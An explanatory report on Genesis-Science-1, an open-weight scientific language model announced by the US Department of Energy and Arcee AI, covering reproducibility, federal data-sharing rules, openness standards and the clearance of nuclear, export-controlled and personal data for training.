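# Open-weight scientific AI models built with government laboratories: reproducibility and the risks of open release

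## What these models are and who builds them

An open-weight scientific AI model is an AI model for research whose learned parameters, or weights, anyone may download, run and alter. Companies and universities have published such models for years. More recently, governments have started to build them too, using public money, public supercomputers and the data and staff of their own laboratories. The leading American example is Genesis-Science-1, which the US Department of Energy (DOE) and Arcee AI, a San Francisco company, announced in July 2026. DOE oversees 17 national laboratories, which hold some of the world's largest supercomputers and decades of experimental data. The project's supporters expect public weights to help other scientists check and repeat work done with the model. However, people who would misuse the model can also download the weights, and the developer cannot withdraw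 copies that have already been downloaded.

### Weights, training and agents

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The numbers inside the function that determine those probabilities are its weights, or parameters. Anyone who has the weights and the fairly short program that does the arithmetic can run the model. Arcee's largest model to date, Trinity Large, has 400 billion weights, which take up about 800 gigabytes when stored at two bytes each, a common format.

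The developer sets the model's weights through pretraining, which starts from random values. The developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text and code, and after each batch shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. It is zero if the model was certain and correct, about 0.7 if it gave the right token an even chance, and about 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. Over trillions of tokens the model picks up a good deal of grammar, chemistry and Fortran, because all of these help it predict the next token. Pretraining takes a lot of computing. Arcee trained the base model of Trinity Large on 2,048 Nvidia B300 processors over 33 days, according to the technology news site The Decoder, which works out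 at about 1.6 million processor-hours. During such a run the developer periodically saves copies of the model's state, called checkpoints. The team can restart from a checkpoint after a crash, and if it publishes the checkpoints, outsiders can study how the model changed as it learned.

A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to follow them, using worked examples, tasks that a person or a program can score, and feedback on the model's answers. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, and anyone who holds the weights can do it without asking the developer. A fusion group could fine-tune a model on its own experimental logs, but someone else could fine-tune the same model for a harmful purpose.

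An AI agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the output to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or a limit stops it. In scientific computing, the commands might compile a program, submit a job to a supercomputer's queue or open the log of a failed run. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so what an agent can do depends heavily on the tools and permissions people give it.

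### Three degrees of access

Most people use AI models as a hosted service, sending text to the supplier's computers through a web page or an API (an interface that lets one program call another). The weights stay with the supplier, which can watch for misuse and can also change or withdraw the model. A laboratory can also host models itself. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has launched a service that gives researchers access to models running on its high-performance computers, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026).

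An open-weight model is one whose weights users can download and run on any suitable hardware. The developer need not explain how it made the model. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code, intermediate checkpoints and logs. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, releases its language models in roughly this way, along with the data mixes and evaluations.

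Journalists and companies often call both kinds of model "open source", which obscures a difference that matters for reproducibility. Genesis-Science-1 would be an open-weight model according to the published plans, in which DOE and Arcee promise the weights, a technical report and some public demonstration material, but not the training data.

### Models that do research and models of a subject

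The phrase "AI model for science" covers two kinds of model. One is a language model trained to do research work, such as reading documentation, repairing code, running simulations and writing up the results. The other is a model of the subject matter itself, trained on data such as genomes, crystal structures or atmospheric records. A weather model of this second kind takes in the current state of the atmosphere and returns a forecast. Evo 2, also of this kind, was trained on genome sequences from all domains of life. It works with DNA sequences and can't be asked to repair simulation code. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* presents it as the largest fully open biological model at the time of its first release in February 2025.

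The Department of Energy's fact sheet *Genesis Mission Models Team* makes much the same division. It lists reasoning models adapted to the department's needs separately from "domain foundation models" for materials, chemistry, physics and biology. It groups the latter with surrogates, which are fast learned stand-ins for slow simulations. Genesis-Science-1 is a language model for research. Agents can connect the two kinds of model, since a language model can call a materials model as a tool. The distinction also matters for safety, because a language model that can discuss biology and a model trained on viral genomes raise different concerns and need different tests.

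### Genesis-Science-1

The project belongs to the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Darío Gil, under secretary for science at the Department of Energy (DOE), directs it. On 22 July 2026, at the mission's first summit, DOE announced that partners had committed more than $800 million in computing, access to models, expertise and money (Department of Energy, 2026). The announcement did not name Genesis-Science-1. Arcee announced the model on its own site the same day and in a press release on 23 July (Arcee AI, 2026). DOE said more about the model on 7 August, when it launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, a standing programme for open-weight science models, with Genesis-Science-1 as the first (Department of Energy, 2026).

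According to Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), the model will be a "trillion-parameter-class" language model, paired with a controlled software system that lets it use tools and records its work. A trillion weights would make it two and a half times as large as Trinity Large. At two bytes each, they would take up about two terabytes, so only institutions with substantial hardware could run the model at full precision. Arcee also plans to build it on the next generation of Trinity models, but doesn't make clear whether the laboratories' material will be included from the start of pretraining or added to a Trinity model that is already mostly trained. Anyone who later wants to trace what the DOE data contributed will need to know when it was added.

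Arcee's Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that a routing step selects a small part of the network for each token, here about 13 billion of the 400 billion weights. It therefore costs far less to run than its size suggests. Arcee built it with two other companies, Prime Intellect and DatologyAI, whose teams are listed as authors in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Singh, Krauss and colleagues, 2026). Mark McQuade founded Arcee in 2023, and until recently it adapted other developers' models, according to *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026). Arcee says its whole 2025 range of models cost about $20 million, including salaries. In September 2026 it raised new funding, at least $150 million according to an unnamed source.

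Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) describes how the company and the national laboratories divide the work. Arcee finds the computing power, curates the training data, pretrains and post-trains the model, builds the system in which it works, and evaluates and releases it. Scientists and engineers at the laboratories supply material that has passed DOE's release review, define representative research tasks, design evaluations and validate the results. The plan does not specify who could stop a release if Arcee and the laboratories disagreed.

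The funding is also unclear. Neither the July pages nor the August statement gives a budget for the model or mentions a payment from DOE to Arcee. Whether Arcee already has the compute is a little unclear too, because on the same day it wrote in one place that it "will secure" the compute and in another that it "has secured" it, while inviting infrastructure firms to offer more. The simplest reading is that Arcee has enough to start and would like some in reserve.

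The first areas of work are to be code modernisation for high-performance computers, experimental analysis, simulation campaigns, materials science and energy systems. Arcee describes a typical job as one where a researcher has an ageing Fortran program, a simulation that stopped halfway and conflicting logs, and has to decide which result to trust and what to run next. Biology is not on this initial list, but DOE includes it, with fusion, earth-system modelling and high-energy physics, among the fields for the open-models initiative as a whole.

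The timetable is short. Universities, companies and laboratories originally had to apply by 6 August to contribute pretraining data and deliver it by 20 August. The Department of Energy (2026) later moved those dates to 14 and 28 August on the contribution portal, which Argonne hosts. Applications to contribute post-training material closed on 25 August, and the material was due by 14 September. Every proposal had to pass a five-stage review. Arcee promised to release the model "later this year", which left about four months between the last delivery of pretraining data and the end of December. Pretraining Trinity Large, a much smaller model, took a month. DOE expects further rounds every three months. These would come too late for a 2026 release and would presumably serve later versions or models.

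Genesis-Science-1 had no known release as of 4 December 2026. The limited evidence from the autumn is consistent with a model still in preparation. In early September, the portal still described the model in the future tense and listed Arcee as the only partner. Late that month, the newest item about open models on the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) page was the 7 August launch. Arcee AI's home page, *Building Open Intelligence*, offers three Trinity models and lists Genesis-Science-1 as an announcement. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, a late-November interview with Gil, covered the mission's first year without mentioning the model. A reporter's omission is weak evidence, but with less than four weeks left in the year, a delay into 2027 looks quite possible.

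Gil discussed the mission's funding in that interview. By then, industry had committed $2.5 billion and other federal agencies more than $5 billion, but Congress had not passed the mission's 2027 budget, and DOE was relying on stopgap funding due to expire on 11 December. Because Arcee supplies the computing, a tight budget would probably affect Genesis-Science-1 mainly by limiting the time laboratory scientists have to prepare data and judge results.

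### Comparable programmes

The closest American counterpart is OMAI (Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science). In August 2025 the National Science Foundation committed $75 million to it and the chip maker Nvidia committed $77 million. The project is led by Ai2, a non-profit that was already fully open before this funding and publishes the Olmo language models it trains with their data, code and checkpoints. Ai2 says its models and datasets have been downloaded more than 50 million times since spring 2024.

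Apertus is a general multilingual model built by Swiss public institutions. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained it on the centre's Alps supercomputer. They released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, along with the training code, checkpoints and the means to reconstruct the training data. Because it is a general model, it is useful here more as a precedent for how a public body can publish a model than as an example of scientific ability.

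Argonne was developing its own language models before the Genesis Mission existed. In its AuroraGPT project, the laboratory trains models on scientific text and code with its Aurora supercomputer. DOE continues to fund this kind of work. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, reported $320 million in awards for AI in science, most of it for national laboratories, including $30 million for Argonne.

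In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released the weights of Intern-S1 in the summer of 2025, a year before DOE's announcement. The model has 241 billion weights and uses 28 billion of them for each token. The laboratory started from an existing open model and continued training it on about five trillion tokens, roughly half of them scientific.

Reflection AI, an American start-up, has a separate agreement with DOE. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* reported in May 2026 that the company will provide models that the department can customise with its own data, and will use DOE's computers to do so, whereas Arcee uses its own. Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, called the company the mission's open-model base, although it had not yet released a frontier open-weight model. Its first, Beam, was still "soon-to-be-released" in October, according to The Daily Upside's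 *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI*. Both Reflection and Arcee claim a central place in the mission's open models, so it is hard to tell how their roles fit together.

### Why laboratories want to hold the weights

The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives four reasons a laboratory may want open weights, in the same words that Arcee uses on its own site. The laboratory may need to keep one version of a model for years. If a supplier retires a hosted model, nobody can exactly rerun published analyses that relied on it. The laboratory may also need to run the model inside its own infrastructure, so that unpublished or restricted data never reaches a company's servers. It may want to retrain the model for a narrow field further than a supplier's options allow. And it may not want its work to depend permanently on one firm's prices and survival.

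Arcee AI also argues that the strongest open models have come from China, and that an institution handling sensitive work has to ask who trained a model and which country's laws govern the company behind it. Arcee has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells American open models, but these are reasonable questions for a weapons or energy laboratory to ask.

It is reasonable to claim that some laboratory work needs a model that the laboratory controls. Laskin went further and told Axios that "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model." The Department of Energy's own practice contradicts him, since it builds its research agents on "the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry". The federal government also has contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leading models are closed.

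That claim also doesn't justify publishing the weights, because a laboratory could keep an old version, protect its data and retrain the model for its field using weights licensed privately from a company. The case for public release has to rest on other benefits, weighed against the risk of misuse. The Department of Energy names shared infrastructure for science, reproducibility, and lower barriers for researchers outside the large institutions.

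DOE cautions that holding the weights does not remove the need for permissions, evaluations, isolated test environments, audit logs and limits on deployment, which the institution doing the work has to design and enforce. The supplier of a hosted service does part of this, for instance by monitoring use and cutting off abusive accounts, but a laboratory that downloads a trillion-weight model has to do all of it itself.

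## What a reproducible model has to publish

DOE bases its open-models initiative on "open science, reproducibility, and responsible AI". For a model that does research, reproducibility can mean that an outsider is able to rerun the tests in the technical report, train the model again, check a piece of research the model did, or test that research's conclusion by other means. Each of these requires different material, and a developer can support one well while making another impossible.

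### Four meanings of "reproducible"

To rerun the published evaluations, an outsider needs the exact weights that the developer tested, the test questions, the prompts around them, the settings that control how the model picks each token, and the program that scores the answers. For an agent, the outsider also needs the same tools and the same limits on time and attempts. But the organisers of Genesis-Science-1 have asked contributors for held-out evaluations, meaning tests kept out of the training data. Once these are public, later models can be trained on them, which makes those models' scores an unreliable measure of ability. Arcee could publish the scoring code, the model's answers and a sample of the questions, and let an outside body test the model on the remaining questions.

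Retraining the model requires the training data in the order the model saw them, the code that cleaned and mixed them, the training code and its settings, and a description of the hardware and software. Few institutions could afford to repeat the whole run, but a team with the data and the checkpoints can repeat part of it. One per cent of Trinity Large's pretraining would take about 16,000 processor-hours, or eleven days on 64 of the same processors if they ran as efficiently as in the original run. If the team resumes training from one published checkpoint and gets a model close to the next, it has good evidence that the developer described that part of the training correctly.

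Researchers usually don't need the training data to check one piece of the model's research. Suppose the model repairs an old Fortran program, runs a simulation with it and reports a result. A second researcher needs the repaired code, the input files, the outputs and a record of what the model did in between. She can compile and run the program without using the model. She needs the weights only if she wants to see whether the model would make the same choices again.

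Another laboratory may be able to confirm a model's conclusion independently without using the model. If the model predicts that a compound is stable at high temperature, the laboratory can make the compound and heat it. To do so, it needs a precise claim and a stated uncertainty. If the confirmation comes from a second AI model, the training data still matter, because two models trained on the same papers may have learned the same mistake.

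The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines the standard American terms for these distinctions. Reproducibility means obtaining consistent computational results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means obtaining consistent results across studies that each collect their own data to answer the same question. Rerunning an evaluation, retraining a model and re-executing its research are all attempts to reproduce a result, while testing the compound in a furnace is an attempt to replicate one.

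The National Academies also say that researchers should publish their input data, a detailed account of their methods, and their computing environment so that others can repeat the analysis, unless data policies prevent it. Researchers may supply the data as a file or as a script that generates it. If a step is nondeterministic, so that nobody can repeat it exactly, they should supply intermediate results and outputs. Large AI training runs are usually nondeterministic because thousands of processors add numbers in slightly varying order and the rounding differences build up. The intermediate results of a training run are its checkpoints and logs.

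The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) uses the two words almost the other way round. Its guidance to agencies defines reproducibility as independent researchers testing a hypothesis "through multiple methods" and consistently getting results that confirm or refute it. It defines replicability as repeating the same study under the same conditions. By these definitions, a chemist could call a finding reproducible because three laboratories had confirmed it in different ways, even if nobody could inspect the model that first suggested it. DOE's announcements about Genesis-Science-1 don't define reproducibility. The National Academies' definition is more useful for judging a model release because it leads to a list of files that readers can check the developer has published.

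### What the federal rules require

Several federal rules affect what DOE and its partners must publish. The hardest case is the text and code that Arcee gathers for pretraining, most of which probably has no connection to the national laboratories.

President Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, signed in May 2025, sets nine standards for federal science, beginning with reproducibility. Under its main publication duty, in section 4(b), agency heads must release the data behind "influential scientific information" and the models that produced it, including any source code. Information is influential if the agency expects it to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. The duty covers only material "within the agency's possession", with exceptions for national security and confidential business information.

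Arcee's pretraining data would fall outside this duty unless Arcee gave DOE a copy. Under the order, agencies must hold contractors to the same rules as employees where practicable, but the duty to publish rests on agency heads, and DOE has not described Arcee as a contractor. The order could matter more once DOE uses the model. If DOE relied on Genesis-Science-1 for an analysis that supported a new efficiency standard for appliances, it might have to publish the model, but the weights would presumably be public by then, and DOE would still not hold the pretraining data. For work with a national-security function, which is a large part of what DOE does, the White House lets the agency head decide whether the order applies.

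OSTP issued instructions for applying the nine standards in June 2025. Agencies should require data-sharing plans in grant applications but need only "encourage" researchers to deposit raw data and code. In its policy brief *Gold Standard Science* (2025), SPARC, a coalition that promotes open access to research, treats the policy as aimed mainly at agencies' internal operations but also expects new compliance work for universities and researchers.

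The Department of Energy (DOE) published its own plan, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), that August. The plan relies heavily on existing measures, above all the department's 2023 plan for public access to research. It also warns that fully recreating an analysis "may be untenable" where that takes scarce supercomputing, and that the department must balance transparency against national security and business secrets. Both exceptions could easily cover a trillion-weight model built with a private company. The department has a stricter practice for models that inform major policy decisions, which calls for clear assumptions, open-source code and results that third parties can replicate or validate. Neither DOE nor Arcee has mentioned applying it to Genesis-Science-1.

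DOE's data-sharing rules have more force, because the department can withhold payments or end an award if the recipient doesn't supply an acceptable data management and sharing plan. Since October 2025, its new research solicitations have had to include requirements for such a plan. Under the Department of Energy's *Data Management and Sharing Plan (DMSP) Requirements* (2025), which sets the terms for grants and similar awards, researchers should plan to release the data displayed in a peer-reviewed paper, and the underlying data, when the paper is published.

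These rules cover unclassified and otherwise unrestricted data "arising from" research that DOE funds in whole or in part. Web pages and books that Arcee collected elsewhere did not arise from DOE research. If DOE had paid for the training, one could argue that the cleaned and filtered collection was a product of funded research and therefore covered, even though the raw pages were not. Even then, DOE lets funding recipients limit sharing to protect confidential business information, intellectual property or American competitiveness.

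Two answers in the DOE Office of Science's *Requirements and Guidance for Digital Research Data Management* narrow the rules further. The lead researcher proposes which data the plan should cover, and the requirement applies to requests for research funding, not to requests for time at a DOE facility. Each facility sets its own terms for those, so a company that received only supercomputer time would not need a plan under the department-wide rules.

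On the laboratories' side, however, the Department of Energy's (DOE) rules would probably cover data that employees generate for Genesis-Science-1 with DOE research funding, because employees who request that funding need a sharing plan even when they are not answering a solicitation. *DOE Requirements and Guidance for Digital Research Data Management* also recommends, but does not require, metadata that show where data came from and what permissions came with them. An outsider would want similar information about a training set.

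*Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the November 2025 order that created the mission, gave the energy secretary 120 days, until late March 2026, to identify initial data and model assets. That work must include "metadata, and provenance tracking", but the order does not call for publication, so DOE could satisfy it with internal records. The secretary must also develop standard data-use and model-sharing agreements for partners, along with policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets. An agreement could oblige Arcee to publish a list of its data, but neither DOE nor Arcee has announced such a term. A LawAI commentary notes that the order cannot itself provide new legal authority, so DOE would have to negotiate for the term.

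In its August 2026 call for contributors, the Department of Energy (DOE) asked organisations to offer open-weight models that "should have transparent provenance with training data and evaluation procedures developed through this initiative". This could mean that the training data and evaluations must be open, or that the model must have a known origin and use data and evaluations from the initiative. On the contribution portal, DOE shortens the requirement to "Models should have transparent provenance". In neither version does DOE define the phrase or specify who must be able to see the provenance. Arcee could therefore show its records to DOE in confidence and reasonably claim to have complied.

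So none of these rules clearly requires a private partner to publish or even list its pretraining data. The most practical way to require this is through the agreement between DOE and the partner.

### Two yardsticks for openness

Outside government, two published standards give a more exact idea of what an open model should include. They disagree about training data.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, issued version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under this definition, people must be able to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, on terms that allow these freedoms. The developer need not release the training data, but must describe where all of the data came from and how it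 selected, labelled and filtered them, and must say where others can obtain the public and purchasable parts. This information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

Critics objected that nobody can fully study or rebuild a system without the data. The Open Source Initiative replied that a stricter rule would exclude fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing data. Both points have some merit for a national laboratory. A public description of restricted data is better than none, but outsiders can't confirm its accuracy from the description alone.

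The Model Openness Framework, which White, Haddad and colleagues proposed in 2024 and the Linux Foundation has adopted, grades a release into three classes. Class III, the lowest, covers the final weights, the architecture and basic documentation, including evaluation results and a description of the data. Class II adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Class I, called "Open Science", also requires the training datasets, the code that prepared them and the intermediate checkpoints. Each part must carry a suitable open licence. A developer that withholds some of its training data could therefore meet the Open Source AI Definition but could not reach Class I.

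### Genesis-Science-1 beside three released models

The table compares the announced contents of Genesis-Science-1 with the contents of three models that anyone can already download. Ai2 released the Olmo 3 family in November 2025, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the weights-only example, in August 2025. "Not promised" means that DOE and Arcee have not announced the item, though they could still add it.

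| Artefact | Genesis-Science-1, as promised | Olmo 3 | Apertus | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Not promised | Yes, as downloads | Scripts to rebuild them | No |
| Data list | Not promised, but contributors will get credit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training code | Not promised | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Not promised | Yes | Yes | No |
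| Training logs | Not promised | Yes | Training curves in the technical report | No |
| Evaluation code | Possibly some, with the workbenches | Yes | Yes | Scripts for some tests |
| Licence | Not named | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

Apache 2.0 is a standard permissive licence that allows commercial use and modification.

The announced terms for Genesis-Science-1 are closer to those of gpt-oss-120b than to those of the two fully open projects. With a suitable licence and thorough documentation, the model could reach Class III of the Model Openness Framework. It would not meet the Open Source AI Definition without training code and a full account of its data.

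The release should be better than an ordinary weights-only one in one respect, because the Department of Energy also promises "public workbench and demonstration artifacts". A workbench here is a research task packaged with the code, data, tools, logs and failed attempts that a scientist would have had to deal with. If the public workbenches are complete, outsiders could rerun realistic tasks and inspect what the model did, which few developers make possible. It is not yet known how many workbenches will be public.

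Arcee AI describes a system that completes scientific computing tasks "while preserving a reproducible record of its work". The record is meant to contain the prompts, tool calls, code changes, datasets and conclusions from each run, which a later researcher could use to check a simulation. It would not show which documents Arcee trained the model on, which it filtered out or what happened during pretraining, although a reader could easily take "reproducible record" to include that information.

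In its post on the project, Arcee AI argues that for a bank, a hospital or a national laboratory, a model is also "the training history, the license" and the supply chain behind it. That is a good argument for publishing the missing training history. The technical report may contain it, but many technical reports describe the pretraining data in only a paragraph or two.

### Whether to publish all the training data

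The strongest argument for publishing the training data is that outsiders can then check whether a model worked out an answer or had already seen it. Suppose Genesis-Science-1 gives the right value for 90 of 100 material properties. If 60 of the 100 values were in its training text and it recalled them all, it correctly predicted only 30 of the other 40, or 75 per cent. Nobody outside Arcee could make this correction without searching the training data. This matters more for a scientific model than for a chatbot, because researchers want to use it on questions that nobody has answered yet.

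Public data would also let researchers look for retracted papers, duplicated records or planted falsehoods, and trace a strange answer back to a likely source. Ai2's OlmoTrace tool already finds passages in Ai2's training data that match a model's output word for word. Smaller laboratories could reuse the data. Since public institutions are contributing data and staff time, it is arguably fair to let the public have the result.

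Copyright is probably the most serious practical objection to publishing training data. Developers train on large amounts of text they do not own. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but he did not extend that protection to the pirated copies the company had kept in a central library. Giving the full training data to anyone who asks is a further act of copying and carries further legal risk. Even publishing a detailed list of the texts carries some risk, because rights holders can use it to identify developers to sue.

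The developers of Apertus avoided this problem by publishing scripts that rebuild its dataset from public sources, instead of handing over every document themselves. But websites change and disappear, so a rebuilt dataset gradually diverges from the original. A developer can at least publish a checksum for each document, a short code calculated from its contents, so that others can tell whether a later copy is identical. Another option is to train only on public-domain and openly licensed text. In 2025, two models of 7 billion weights trained on the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of such text, performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama at that size. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about a model more than a hundred times larger.

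Privacy is harder to fix with a script. Web text contains names, addresses and medical details, and laboratory logs can contain usernames and private messages. Filters miss some of this, and a developer cannot recall a dataset after people have copied it. Withholding the data gives only partial protection, because models memorise some of their training data. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted personal contact details from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by prompting it. Developers should think hard before training a public model on text that is too private to publish.

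Some documents may also be hazardous, and a developer that filters them out of the training data has a reason not to publish even a list of them, because the list would help people find them. This justifies withholding particular items, but it does little to justify secrecy about ordinary physics papers or Fortran manuals.

Companies also have a commercial objection. How to choose and mix data is among a model developer's most valuable knowledge, and Arcee, which is also supplying the computing power, may reasonably expect to keep some advantage in return. But DOE has bargaining power because it is providing scarce material and expert labour, and it could ask Arcee for a full list of the data without asking for the exact mixture.

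A sensible minimum would be a public list of sources with the date, licence and approximate size of each and the filters applied, describing restricted or hazardous sources only in general terms. Arcee could keep the full collection in an archive that approved outsiders could search, for instance to check whether it contains a test question. Together, the list and archive would answer most questions about contamination and origin. They would not let the public retrain the model, and DOE should say so plainly if it chooses this course.

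The case for publishing the laboratories' material is stronger, because that material has to pass DOE's release review first. If the review clears a dataset for the public, DOE has already dealt with most of the legal and security objections to publishing it. If the review clears the dataset only for Arcee's use in training, DOE needs to explain why it is safe to train a public model on data that the public may not see. The terms let outside contributors keep ownership of their material and specify how others may handle it. If DOE and Arcee did not ask the first contributors for publication rights, they would have to go back to each one for permission.

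## Clearing laboratory data for a public model

Before the programme can train Genesis-Science-1 on a laboratory's data, it has to select the data and the laboratory has to clear them for release. The programme selects data mostly for their usefulness, while the laboratory clears them on legal and security grounds. The usual clearance procedures rely on the laboratory being able to withdraw a document if its reviewers were wrong to clear it, but nobody can withdraw model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

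### From application to delivery

DOE set up two contribution tracks. The foundation track accepts scientific text, code, documentation and structured collections. Arcee can use these for pretraining or, later, for midtraining (continued training on a more selective mix of data) and context extension (training on longer inputs). The post-training track accepts complete research environments, tasks with scoring programs, held-out evaluations and examples worked through by experts. An organisation could apply to both tracks with different material.

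The Department of Energy says the application form collects only descriptions and metadata. Applicants describe the scientific work, list what is ready, name the experts who could support it and propose terms of use. Excluding files is a sensible precaution, because uploading a controlled document by mistake would create a security incident before anyone had read the proposal.

Proposals then go through five gates, in a process that DOE governs with input from universities, laboratories and companies. DOE hasn't published the criteria, but the gates' names give some idea of them. Scientific fit presumably means relevance to the model's fields. Rights and handling should cover whether the contributor may offer the material and who may hold it. For expert and evaluation readiness, the contributor needs people who can say what a correct result looks like. Technical integration concerns whether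 Arcee's systems can use the material. The fifth gate is final programme selection. No gate is named for security or misuse. DOE's separate release review covers those questions for laboratory material, but it is unclear whether a university's dataset gets an equivalent check.

The first round left contributors little time to clear data. They had 14 days between the application deadline and the delivery date for foundation data, and 20 days for post-training material. No laboratory could plausibly clear a large, unreviewed archive that quickly, so the first round probably favoured material that was already public. However, Arcee AI says the most useful material is often messy, and asks for partial runs, compiler errors and odd interfaces. Scientists rarely prepare such files for publication, so the files are slow to clear and may have to wait for the later rounds.

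### How laboratories review material

DOE classes datasets and software as scientific and technical information, along with papers and reports, according to *What is STI?* from its Office of Scientific and Technical Information. Each laboratory runs its own review. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, an online system labels each cleared item either "Unlimited Release" or "Controlled Publication", which is for unclassified material that is still restricted. UCOR, a contractor at Oak Ridge, tells staff in *Be sure public release items receive appropriate reviews* that its classification office must approve anything in a classified subject area before it goes on a public website or into a public briefing.

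Reviewers compare the material with classification guides, which list topics and how to treat each one. The Department of Energy had 128 such guides at its 2022 review, and 88 of them contained a total of 3,374 topics of national security information.

A trained reviewer can apply these guides to a 12-page paper, but training data can be too large to read in full. A large simulation campaign might leave 50 million lines of logs, or a million pages at 50 lines a page. A reviewer who read 500 pages a day would need 2,000 working days. A laboratory would therefore have to search the files with software and read only a sample. Software finds standard markings easily but can miss sensitive content that nobody marked.

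If reviewers read *n* randomly chosen documents and find no problems, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate of problems is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean documents, the rate could still be almost one in 1,000, or nearly 1,000 bad documents in a collection of a million. DOE hasn't said how it reviews collections of this size.

### Nuclear information

Nuclear weapons information is the most serious case. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing plutonium or enriched uranium, or using those materials to generate energy, unless the Department of Energy (DOE) has declassified it. Such information is restricted even if no official has marked it. Restricted Data never becomes public automatically with age (DOE, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, 2018), so a reviewer can't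 clear a report merely because it dates from 1955.

Information can also remain classified after it appears in the open literature. DOE requires a review of new documents that draw on such literature, and warns that commenting on it can damage national security. If a DOE weapons expert removed a page from the web text that Arcee collects and outsiders learned of it, they could take the removal as a hint that the page was accurate.

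When Restricted Data get into an ordinary report, security staff can trace the recipients, collect the copies and wipe the computers. If someone found Restricted Data in the training data while the model was still being trained, Arcee could destroy the affected checkpoints and resume from an earlier one. After release, DOE would have no list of recipients, and it could hardly warn the public without confirming that the weights contained something worth extracting.

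Unclassified controlled nuclear information (UCNI), a lower tier, includes security measures at nuclear sites and certain design details of defence facilities. The Atomic Energy Act prohibits its unauthorised dissemination, as DOE notes in OSTI's *Handling/Access Restriction Markings in STI Products*. UCNI may appear in routine documents, such as an equipment manual that contains a floor plan. An employee can show the manual to a colleague who needs it for the job, but a public model cannot check whether an anonymous user needs the information.

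Reviewers can also be too strict. The Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008) revised the rules partly to stop officials from applying UCNI controls too broadly. A laboratory with two weeks to deliver its data may find it easier to drop a whole manual than to remove two pages, which would also keep the other 300 pages out of the model's training data.

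### Export controls

Export rules cover a wider range of unclassified technology. DOE's rule, 10 CFR Part 810, governs the transfer of nuclear technology, such as reactor and enrichment know-how, to foreign countries and nationals. The Commerce Department's regulations cover goods and technology with civil and military uses, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military technology.

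All three have exclusions for public information, which matter a great deal for an open model. Berkeley Lab's *Export Compliance Fundamental Research Decision Tree* (2020) has users check whether the technology is already published, or intended for publication, without restrictions from sponsors, authors, inventors or any federal agency. It also covers military funding, non-disclosure agreements, unpublished inventions and closed source code. An open-source fluid-dynamics program would normally pass easily, but a reactor-design code that the laboratory shares only with approved users would not.

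DOE can't always clear data on its own. *Best Management Practices for Releasing ITAR Technology into the Public Domain*, from NNSA, the part of DOE that maintains the nuclear arsenal, warns that military technical data need State Department approval for release even when DOE paid for the research. The State Department also holds that no research on high explosives counts as "fundamental", a category with looser rules, so a laboratory can't clear an explosives simulation just by calling it basic science.

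An export licence normally names a recipient, a destination and a use, none of which is specified for a public download. Export rules could apply even before release, because sharing controlled source code with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, which Berkeley Lab calls a "deemed export". A laboratory that sent such code to Arcee would have to know who at the company could open it. It is also unclear whether releasing the weights would legally "publish" an unpublished document used in training if users could recover only parts of it. It is prudent to establish that each item is public, or may lawfully become public, before anyone trains a model on it.

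### Data that belong to companies and people

DOE's laboratories have to protect the samples, designs and software that companies bring to their X-ray sources and supercomputers. Some protections expire after a set period. According to OSTI, results from a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) can remain protected for up to five years after they are produced. Under terms introduced in 2019, data from federally funded small-business research stay protected for 20 years from the award.

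A laboratory can keep a dataset closed until its protection ends, but it can't restrict what a model has learned from the data once the model is public. If data are protected until 2029, the laboratory has to leave them out of a model released in 2026 and offer them for a later version. Unpatented inventions need similar care, because early disclosure can forfeit patent rights in countries that allow no grace period.

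The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), a set of template contracts for a separate Genesis Mission funding call, includes a data use agreement that forbids parties to exchange personal data without written authorisation. They must remove identifying details from any personal data used in training, assess whether someone could restore them, and use synthetic data to test for leaks. These are good precautions for Genesis-Science-1 too, because a laboratory can correct a worker's radiation dose in its own database but can't correct model weights that other people have downloaded.

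### Harmless items in combination

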